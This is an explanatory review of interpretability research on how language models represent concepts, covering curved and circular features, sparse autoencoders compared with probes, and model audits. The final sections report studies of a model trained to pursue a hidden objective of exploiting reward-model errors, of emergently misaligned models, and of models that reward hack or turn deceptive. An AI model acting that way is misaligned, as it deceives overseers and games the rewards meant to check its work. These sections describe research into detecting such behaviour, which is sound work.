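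If the quantity can fall anywhere on the circle, like the hand of a clock, the dictionary ends up with many features that each cover a short stretch of it. Four features pointing right, up, left and down can rebuild any point exactly, but the point at 45 degrees needs two of them, with a total L1 penalty of 1.41λ. As with absorption, a single feature pointing straight at it lowers the penalty, here to λ, so training favours adding a fifth feature. Training then favours adding features in the remaining gaps for the same reason.

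### Circles in real models

A feature that takes up two dimensions may really be two simpler features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might. A circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate restricts the other under any rotation of the axes.

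To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked between 9th and 28th of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers did not know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

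They then asked two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" At the word "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried other points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral, so having the circle is not enough to do the task.

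It is less clear whether the arcs between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

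Activations did not fill the arcs either when the model was uncertain between two days. They mostly moved towards the centre along the line for one of the days. At an early layer, small movements near a day had little effect on later layers, but movements between days had a large effect. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, though they warn that low sensitivity has not yet been established as a sign of a separate state. If they are right, seven detectors describe the weekdays better than a continuous curve does. But names of days are unusually discrete, and the researchers did not test quantities like colour.

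### Counting characters to the end of a line

A character count can take far more values than the days of the week, and models need one to write text with lines of limited width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, which leaves room for eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its full stop and the space before it, so Haiku should break the line. The input doesn't state the limit or the count, so Haiku has to compute both from a list of tokens of varying length.

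The researchers began with an attribution graph, which showed features for the width of earlier lines and for the position in the current line. Together, these activate features for the number of characters remaining, which combine with a "say aluminum" feature to activate a feature that predicts a line break. Ten features represent the current position. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. Usually two are active at once.

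They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Each of the ten features points to a place along the curve, and mixing two neighbouring features approximates the stretch between them. A weighted sum can also predict the count very well, so the researchers could easily have concluded that the model stores it along a straight line.

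The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the width. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying numbers from that token with numbers from the current one. If the count and the width were each a single number, their product would keep rising as either grew, with no peak where the two are close. On a circle, each is an angle. If the head first rotates the count's angle by a fixed amount δ, the product of the two positions becomes:

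$$\cos(\theta_{\text{width}} - \theta_{\text{count}} - \delta)$$

This is largest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, whatever the width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of the model's attention heads rotate the curve in this way. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so Haiku combines several heads with different offsets.

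### What each description predicts

The ten features and the curve describe the same activations. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count, Haiku changed its decision about the line break to match. Both descriptions predict this result, because a different count turns on different position features and corresponds to a different point on the curve.

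The features were better for finding the mechanism. The researchers first tried without them and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The features also capture distinctions that a single curve leaves out. Three of them cover roughly characters 20 to 45, but one responds to lines of any width, one responds more strongly to wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line.

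The curve better explained why the parts fit together. After finding one head that rotates it, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist, because one head's output is almost a straight line and cannot form the curve for the characters remaining. The geometry also explains an odd pattern in the features' directions. Each feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours, points slightly away from those further along, and resembles those still further away. Packing many ordered values into six dimensions produces this rippling pattern, which in a catalogue would look like unexplained connections between unrelated entries. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra effort of understanding a simple structure through many small pieces.

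Neither description would have led directly to one of their most striking results, which came from examining what else the counting heads do. They found that these heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. Inserting it into the aluminum text diverted the heads' attention and disrupted Haiku's prediction of the line break. Most of the other 179 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

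Open models have similar features for counting. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes features whose strength rises and then falls as the line gets longer, and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty with dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks. They could tell these features apart only after measuring them on text with known line widths.

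### Three accounts of addition

Addition, such as 36 + 59 = 95, is a harder test because researchers have described it in three ways that seem to conflict.

The first account is a "bag of heuristics". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues describe neurons that each recognise a simple numerical pattern and make the matching answers more likely. When the correct answer is 95, one neuron might favour answers in the nineties, another odd answers, and a third answers ending in 5. Together they make 95 more likely, though no single neuron adds the numbers.

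The second example comes from the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds two numbers, one path estimates the sum. Another uses a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. This feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Covering every pair of last digits this way would take 55 entries if the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

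The third account, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), proposes that models store numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line. A circle with period 10 records the last digit, so each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. On this circle, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position for 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. On a circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees is the position for 95. The period-100 circle could identify the answer alone, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so small errors would blur them, whereas the period-10 circle separates them by 36 degrees.

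*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects these accounts by tracing addition to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The 28 neurons that matter most make up about 0.2% of one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced accuracy only to 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers.

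The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 group fires in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and its output vector points to a position on a circle with period 5. For a given sum, the neurons in a group fire at different strengths, and their outputs add up to a vector that points to the answer's position on the group's circle.

Some of these neurons also look like lookup entries. On questions about the time of day, one period-5 neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other set of weights responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. These neurons multiply the two responses, so this one detects the combination. On questions about hours, days or months, about 17 of the 28 neurons respond to one number with the gate and the other number with the second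 set of weights, but none do this on plain sums.

The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they seem, because the heuristics describe when each neuron fires and the circles describe what the neurons' outputs add up to. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off those two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. Someone using either description would have predicted this. The heuristics are not an arbitrary collection, though, since the neurons' periods match those of the circles they write to. The lookup features come from a different model, Haiku, and from transcoders, which can divide one pattern among many units, so it is unknown whether similar neurons underlie them.

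The evidence for the circles also has limits. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answer with them only by making them ten times their usual size, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

### A circle that the model does not use for adding

Surprisingly, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it could rotate around its circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the intermediate result from this question into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114).

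Even when the model gave the wrong month, copying its intermediate result in this way recovered the correct number 63% of the time. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June. The study did not trace how the model does this conversion.

This is consistent with the finding that the weekday circle affects answers, since the circle at the word "Monday" can supply the day in the question even if the model does the addition elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B adds at the final token, where the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until several layers after the sum had appeared. A clean circle is therefore no better evidence of how a model computes something than a readable feature is.

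### How a curve can use up a dictionary

If a dictionary can always improve slightly by adding another entry along a curve, common curves could take up entries that rare concepts need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assumed that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the error on a feature with n dictionary entries is proportional to 1/n^β. An ordinary feature needs only one entry, but the error on a curve with a small β keeps falling slowly as the curve gets more entries.

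When β is smaller than α, the number of features D that a dictionary of size N discovers grows as:

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger captures only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary. A dictionary with 100 million entries captured 3 million features, because the other 97 million entries were used on the manifold.

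Real dictionaries may not use many entries to cover one curve. In the experiments that showed slow, steady improvement, every point was the same distance from the centre. When the strength of the feature also varied, as it seems to in real models, SAEs stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. Michaud and colleagues also looked for the clusters of nearly identical directions that a heavily covered curve would produce. They found few in SAEs for a Gemma 2 model and more in SAEs for InceptionV1, though the ones in InceptionV1 could be duplicates. For Haiku's character count, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. Curves are therefore a possible cause of missing rare features, but nobody has shown that they are a major one.

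### Dictionaries whose entries have several dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the dictionary to suit such features. They prove that if a feature fills d dimensions and at most k directions can be active at once, with k less than d, the number of directions needed for an error of ε grows at least in proportion to:

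$$(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$$

When only one direction is active at a time, reducing the error on a circle tenfold takes at least about ten times as many directions. For a feature that fills six dimensions, it takes about 100,000 times as many with one active direction and 100 times as many with two. They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the dictionary can already rebuild the feature. The proof assumes the feature always has the same strength, which is also the condition under which Michaud and colleagues saw the problem.

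One remedy is to make each entry a group of directions that switches on or off as a whole. The version for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. In Mistral 7B, one group contained the complete ring of months, which an ordinary SAE had spread over a dozen main features. Removing that group's part of the activation cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in places where one should come next.

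For GPT-2, they compared the groups with three ordinary designs that had the same number of directions:

| Measure | Groups | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First-letter features fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Label accuracy | 83.2% | 88.4% |

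The fourth measure is the fairest test of whether an entry captures a whole family, because each method can use up to six directions to identify, for example, which weekday a text mentions. The absorption score for families favours the groups, since it compares a unit of six directions with single features.

The groups lose about four times as much prediction quality as the best ordinary SAE (1.3% versus 0.3%), and their labels are less accurate. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six-dimensional space. A catalogue of groups would be shorter, but someone would still have to describe what happens inside each group.

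### Geometry and neurons at the same company

Much of this work comes from Goodfire, including the studies of growing dictionaries and calendar arithmetic. In October 2026 the company also published Cammarata's argument that ordinary neurons are mostly readable. It continued its work on geometry in November, when Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether they could improve a model by correcting the shape of its internal representations.

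Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to place numbers more accurately on the circles it uses for addition, without training it on the answers. Its accuracy on calendar questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the answers. They also found that the model represents the character count as a helix, and trained it to follow an ideal helix more closely. The average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, though ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

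This shows that the geometry is closely connected to the behaviour, but the improved shapes do not explain the gains. When Todd and colleagues copied only the corrected positions into the original model, accuracy on calendar questions rose by one percentage point and the line-break error fell by 0.6 characters. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most on the calendar task recovered most of the improvement. Training towards the ideal circles must therefore also have changed something important that the geometric account did not include.

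The company's two lines of research fit together well for addition. A catalogue could correctly describe one of the 28 neurons as firing for odd sums, and the geometry explains how that neuron's output combines with the others to give an answer. The two lines fit together less well for the character count. In Haiku, attention heads in the first two layers build the curve in the residual stream, so even a perfect catalogue of neurons would not explain where the count comes from.

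## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

A dictionary that misses the shape of a curve or some rare concepts should still help people detect or change what a model does, as long as its features capture much of what the model computes. Methods that assume nothing about features should do worse, at least on hard tasks. Researchers can test this without knowing the model's true features, by comparing a dictionary with the simplest alternatives on a practical task.

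Four studies from 2025 compared SAEs with simpler methods, and in each one the simpler methods did better on at least some tasks. The usual alternative for detection is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for labelled examples. For steering, the alternative is often a written instruction.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. It took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for these models. A language model wrote passages containing each concept. Methods that need training got 72 passages with each concept and 72 without it. The test passages included hard cases that used a related word in another sense. For example, a hard case for the concept of a river bank might mention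 a bank that lends money.

The detection score, called AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work the concept into the answer. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (a), following the instruction (b) and reading fluently (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

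$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. For example, a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge scores zero if the user asked for a soup recipe.

One of the simplest methods, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it. If the averages are (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, the difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. An activation of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 for the concept. To steer with a strength of 3, the researchers would add (3, 0) to that activation, which gives (5.5, 4).

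| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
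| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs' poor detection score comes largely from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training passages, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They note that the published labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract patterns. But even the better-chosen features only matched a classifier based on word counts, which used nothing from inside the model. Word counts probably did well because the language model that wrote the passages used predictable vocabulary, so this part of the test is weak evidence of how well any method detects the concepts inside the model being studied.

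Better labels would not obviously fix steering, because using the training passages to choose features slightly lowered the steering score. The gap between detection and steering is clearer for the probe, which had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A direction that works well for detecting a concept often works poorly for steering. Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin, and its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, scored slightly lower on the larger model than on the smaller one.

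*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that SAEs can steer nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. The earlier scores therefore understated how well the dictionaries' features can steer. In Wu and colleagues' results, however, LoRA was well behind prompting. Part of the appeal of SAEs is also that they find features without labelled examples. The supervised procedure needs such examples, and someone who has them can use them to train ReFT-r1 or LoRA directly.

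### Probing with scarce, noisy or shifted data

A probe trained on plenty of good data leaves little room for improvement, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions where features should help most. With only a few examples, an ordinary probe can fit chance patterns in the data because it can use every direction in activation space. A probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to do this.

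They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated how someone would choose a method in practice. For each task, they selected the method with the best score on a separate validation set and recorded its test score, first with only the standard classifiers available and then with SAE probes added. Choosing the best of the many SAEs by test score would have overstated how well SAEs perform. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score across tasks.

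With ample, balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. This made the validation labels unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The SAE probe again did no better.

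The SAE probes also often generalised worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, they found that the feature was most active on the English version and did not fire at all on the French. The label was accurate for English text but did not indicate this limit.

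Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a positive result with classifiers trained to detect requests related to bioweapons. Classifiers that used features beat those that used raw activations in a few scenarios, although the researchers described raw activations as a strong baseline and noted that features added considerable complexity. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest value on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

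However, the standard probes in that comparison still used only the last token. Taking the highest value of each residual stream coordinate works badly because those coordinates have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the alternative.

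### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison on a safety task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones made an innocent request about harmful text, such as counting its words. The final test used prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks and innocent requests.

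An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

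They also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so that it could use everything the dictionary had kept. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Its score on unfamiliar prompts was about 0.95, which means that it ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in one pair out of 20, instead of one in 1,000. Some of the information that identifies harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts must therefore be in the reconstruction error, or be harder to read after reconstruction.

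Features did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking at punctuation. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the SAE. That probe scored so close to the maximum that the test could show an SAE doing worse, but not much better.

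Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and their team gave SAE research lower priority. They were also impressed by the probes and suggested using them to monitor deployed models, since this takes little compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a recent example, in which probes detect in real time when a model is reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task).

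### Do better dictionaries do better work?

The dictionaries in these tests might not have been good enough. If so, designs that reconstruct activations more accurately should also do better on practical tasks. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features, and scored them on eight measures. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, but the benchmark was mainly designed to compare SAEs with one another.

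One test starts with a classifier that has learned from biased data to use a person's gender to guess their profession. The researchers set a small number of gender features to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. This test is stricter than steering because it works only if the chosen features hold nearly all of the information about gender, while steering can succeed by adjusting one or two important features.

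Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and their features were easier to label. But with most designs they did worse on this test, probably because information about gender was spread over more features. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size and did best on five of the eight measures, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading designs. So better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in probing across two years of new designs.

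The benchmark's reliability limits these conclusions. Chanin later found serious faults in the tests that measure how precisely a dictionary can remove a concept, so the Matryoshka result on those tests should be treated with caution. On the test that classifies texts with a single feature, all the SAEs clearly beat single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. But those coordinates are a weak baseline, and dictionaries with random directions scored almost as well as trained ones on the same test.

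### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In each case, the researchers chose a concept in advance and used a method to detect, add or remove it. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to do worse than simpler methods on such tasks, because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, and chat models have already been trained to follow instructions, including instructions to mention something.

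They argue that SAEs have an advantage when researchers don't know which concepts are relevant, even if the concepts themselves are familiar. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline. A probe for "surprise" helps only if the researcher already suspects that surprise matters. An SAE's dictionary supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can search them for those that predict clicks.

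Peng and colleagues point to two kinds of positive result. First, Movva and colleagues used SAEs to find concepts that predict the party of speakers in Congress and engagement with headlines. Their dictionary for headlines included features for protests, economic inequality and direct requests. Second, Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations and found a feature for additions in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for this. The study of Haiku's line breaks also fits this argument, since the researchers used features to find the mechanism.

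This distinction explains the pattern of results well, but feature detectors also need to be compared with simpler methods for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues made two such comparisons. In a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that fires on punctuation separated the two classes surprisingly well, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe, trained on the same data, over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, so the simpler method led to the same discovery.

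The other dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature often disagreed with the labels, and many of those sentences were in fact ungrammatical. 25% of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. An ordinary probe also exposed the labelling errors. The feature was clearly more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences but about equally accurate across all sentences, so it must have been somewhat less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

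These cases suited the simpler method because each involved one dominant pattern and had labels to train on. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only the most important pattern, while a dictionary can separate many at once. Another unsupervised method may be a stronger competitor to SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Like an SAE, this method can suggest concepts that nobody specified, but it needs no fixed list of features.

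### Neurons chosen without labelled examples

If ordinary neurons are as readable as the recent studies suggest, they may offer some of the benefits of a dictionary without the need to train one. Shone and Dunlap tested this in open models. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic description, and the words its output vector makes more likely. Neither method used labelled examples of the behaviour.

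The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, which compares a text's overall meaning with a description. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result for neurons that were not trained for the task, and it suggests they may be useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has yet collected examples. Someone still has to produce the descriptions, but the same descriptions can serve many tasks.

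Adding more of a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as trained steering methods did. One possible reason is that the model's later layers already respond to that vector, whereas a probe's direction only has to separate two sets of activations. Matching trained steering methods is a modest achievement, since nearly all of them did far worse than prompting on Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The advantage over SAEs is mainly that neurons require less compute. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped show how.

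### What it means to lose to a probe

A dictionary of accurate features can perform worse than a probe. In the imaginary network with 1,000 animal features, suppose someone wants to detect texts about large animals. A probe can learn the size direction from labelled examples. Using the dictionary would require hundreds of entries, and a probe limited to 16 of them would miss most large animals, even if every entry were correct and used by a circuit in the network. "Harmful intent" may similarly be a category that matters to people but doesn't correspond to a small set of features in the model.

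Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a probe on unfamiliar data. An ideal SAE would have features for misleading patterns, such as question marks, as well as relevant ones, so a probe restricted to a few of its features could still pick the wrong ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that the model's true features might give only a mild advantage.

How far a defeat should lower someone's confidence depends on how likely it was in either case. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a dictionary's features are the model's own. They expect such a dictionary to lose to a probe 60% of the time, and a dictionary of false features to lose 90% of the time. After one defeat, their confidence should be:

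$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.4$$

Four independent defeats would lower it to 16%, but the four studies from 2025 were far from independent. All of them used Gemma 2 models and tested Gemma Scope SAEs, although some also tested others, so a fault in Gemma Scope could have affected all four. The studies provide much stronger evidence against the usefulness of these SAEs for known concepts, because they measured usefulness.

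Even if the feature detectors had outperformed simpler methods, that would not have proved the features real. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, word counts detected concepts almost as well as probes, even though they contain no information about the model. Successful steering is better evidence because it shows that a direction affects the output, but the model might never use that direction on its own.

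Some individual findings reveal more about the features than the rankings do. The living-room feature is a real pattern, but its label is too broad, and anyone who relied on that label to monitor French text would have missed every case that depended on it. Accuracy fell on reconstructed activations because the dictionary leaves out information, which better labels cannot restore. Neither fault was obvious on familiar English data, where the feature scored 0.99 and reconstruction lowered the probe's score by only 0.002.

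## Use in audits of models and in scientific discovery

Feature detectors should be more useful in audits than on benchmarks, because an auditor often doesn't know in advance what is wrong with a model. In several cases, researchers have learned something about a model from its features, though they might sometimes have learned the same thing with a simpler method.

### A model with a hidden objective

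*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports a blind auditing trial at Anthropic. The researchers first taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. One such error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors, and it began to exploit others that the training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly.

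Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it did not find the objective.

The trial does not isolate what the SAEs contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Someone who searched the data for "reward model" could have found the incriminating documents without looking inside the model. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access.

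A fairer comparison would give every auditor the same data and vary only the tools. AI agents make such comparisons easier to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method for turning activations into written descriptions and gave it to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data. Access to a model's internals can therefore make up for missing data, although this tool was not a dictionary of features.

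### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used an SAE to look for the cause.

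The researchers trained the SAE, which had 2.1 million features, on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most. They steered the original model with each of these features to see which ones made it malicious, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

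The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Six of the others have some connection with sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or scathing reviews. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

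These labels suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it to give bad advice strengthens the characters that would give it, which also do other bad things. However, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors. None of the misaligned models behaved quite like a model steered with any single feature.

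The explanation holds beyond GPT-4o and its particular SAE. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Increasing the activation of a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering also brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then traced the features to documents in a sample of one million web pages and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

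### Whether the personas needed a dictionary

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Their tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

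Across the models Wang and colleagues compared, the feature's rise perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. But they had chosen the feature partly because it rose in nine of the misaligned models, so this separation is weaker evidence than it seems. The coding result is a better test because they hadn't used that model to choose the feature. Anyone relying on the feature as a warning would also need to know how often it gives false alarms after many other kinds of harmless training.

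Some evidence for the persona explanation came from outside the SAE. Wang and colleagues also used rewards to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, to give bad answers. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", so a reader could have guessed that personas were involved. GPT-4o does not normally write out such reasoning, so its auditors would not have had this clue.

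Repairing the model did not require features either. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was down to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

Features helped most with forming the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. When they compared activations on the training examples alone, without the 44 test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activations had risen most. An auditor could have noticed them by reading 100 labels. But Wang and colleagues still needed a test that measured the misbehaviour to find out which of the 100 caused it.

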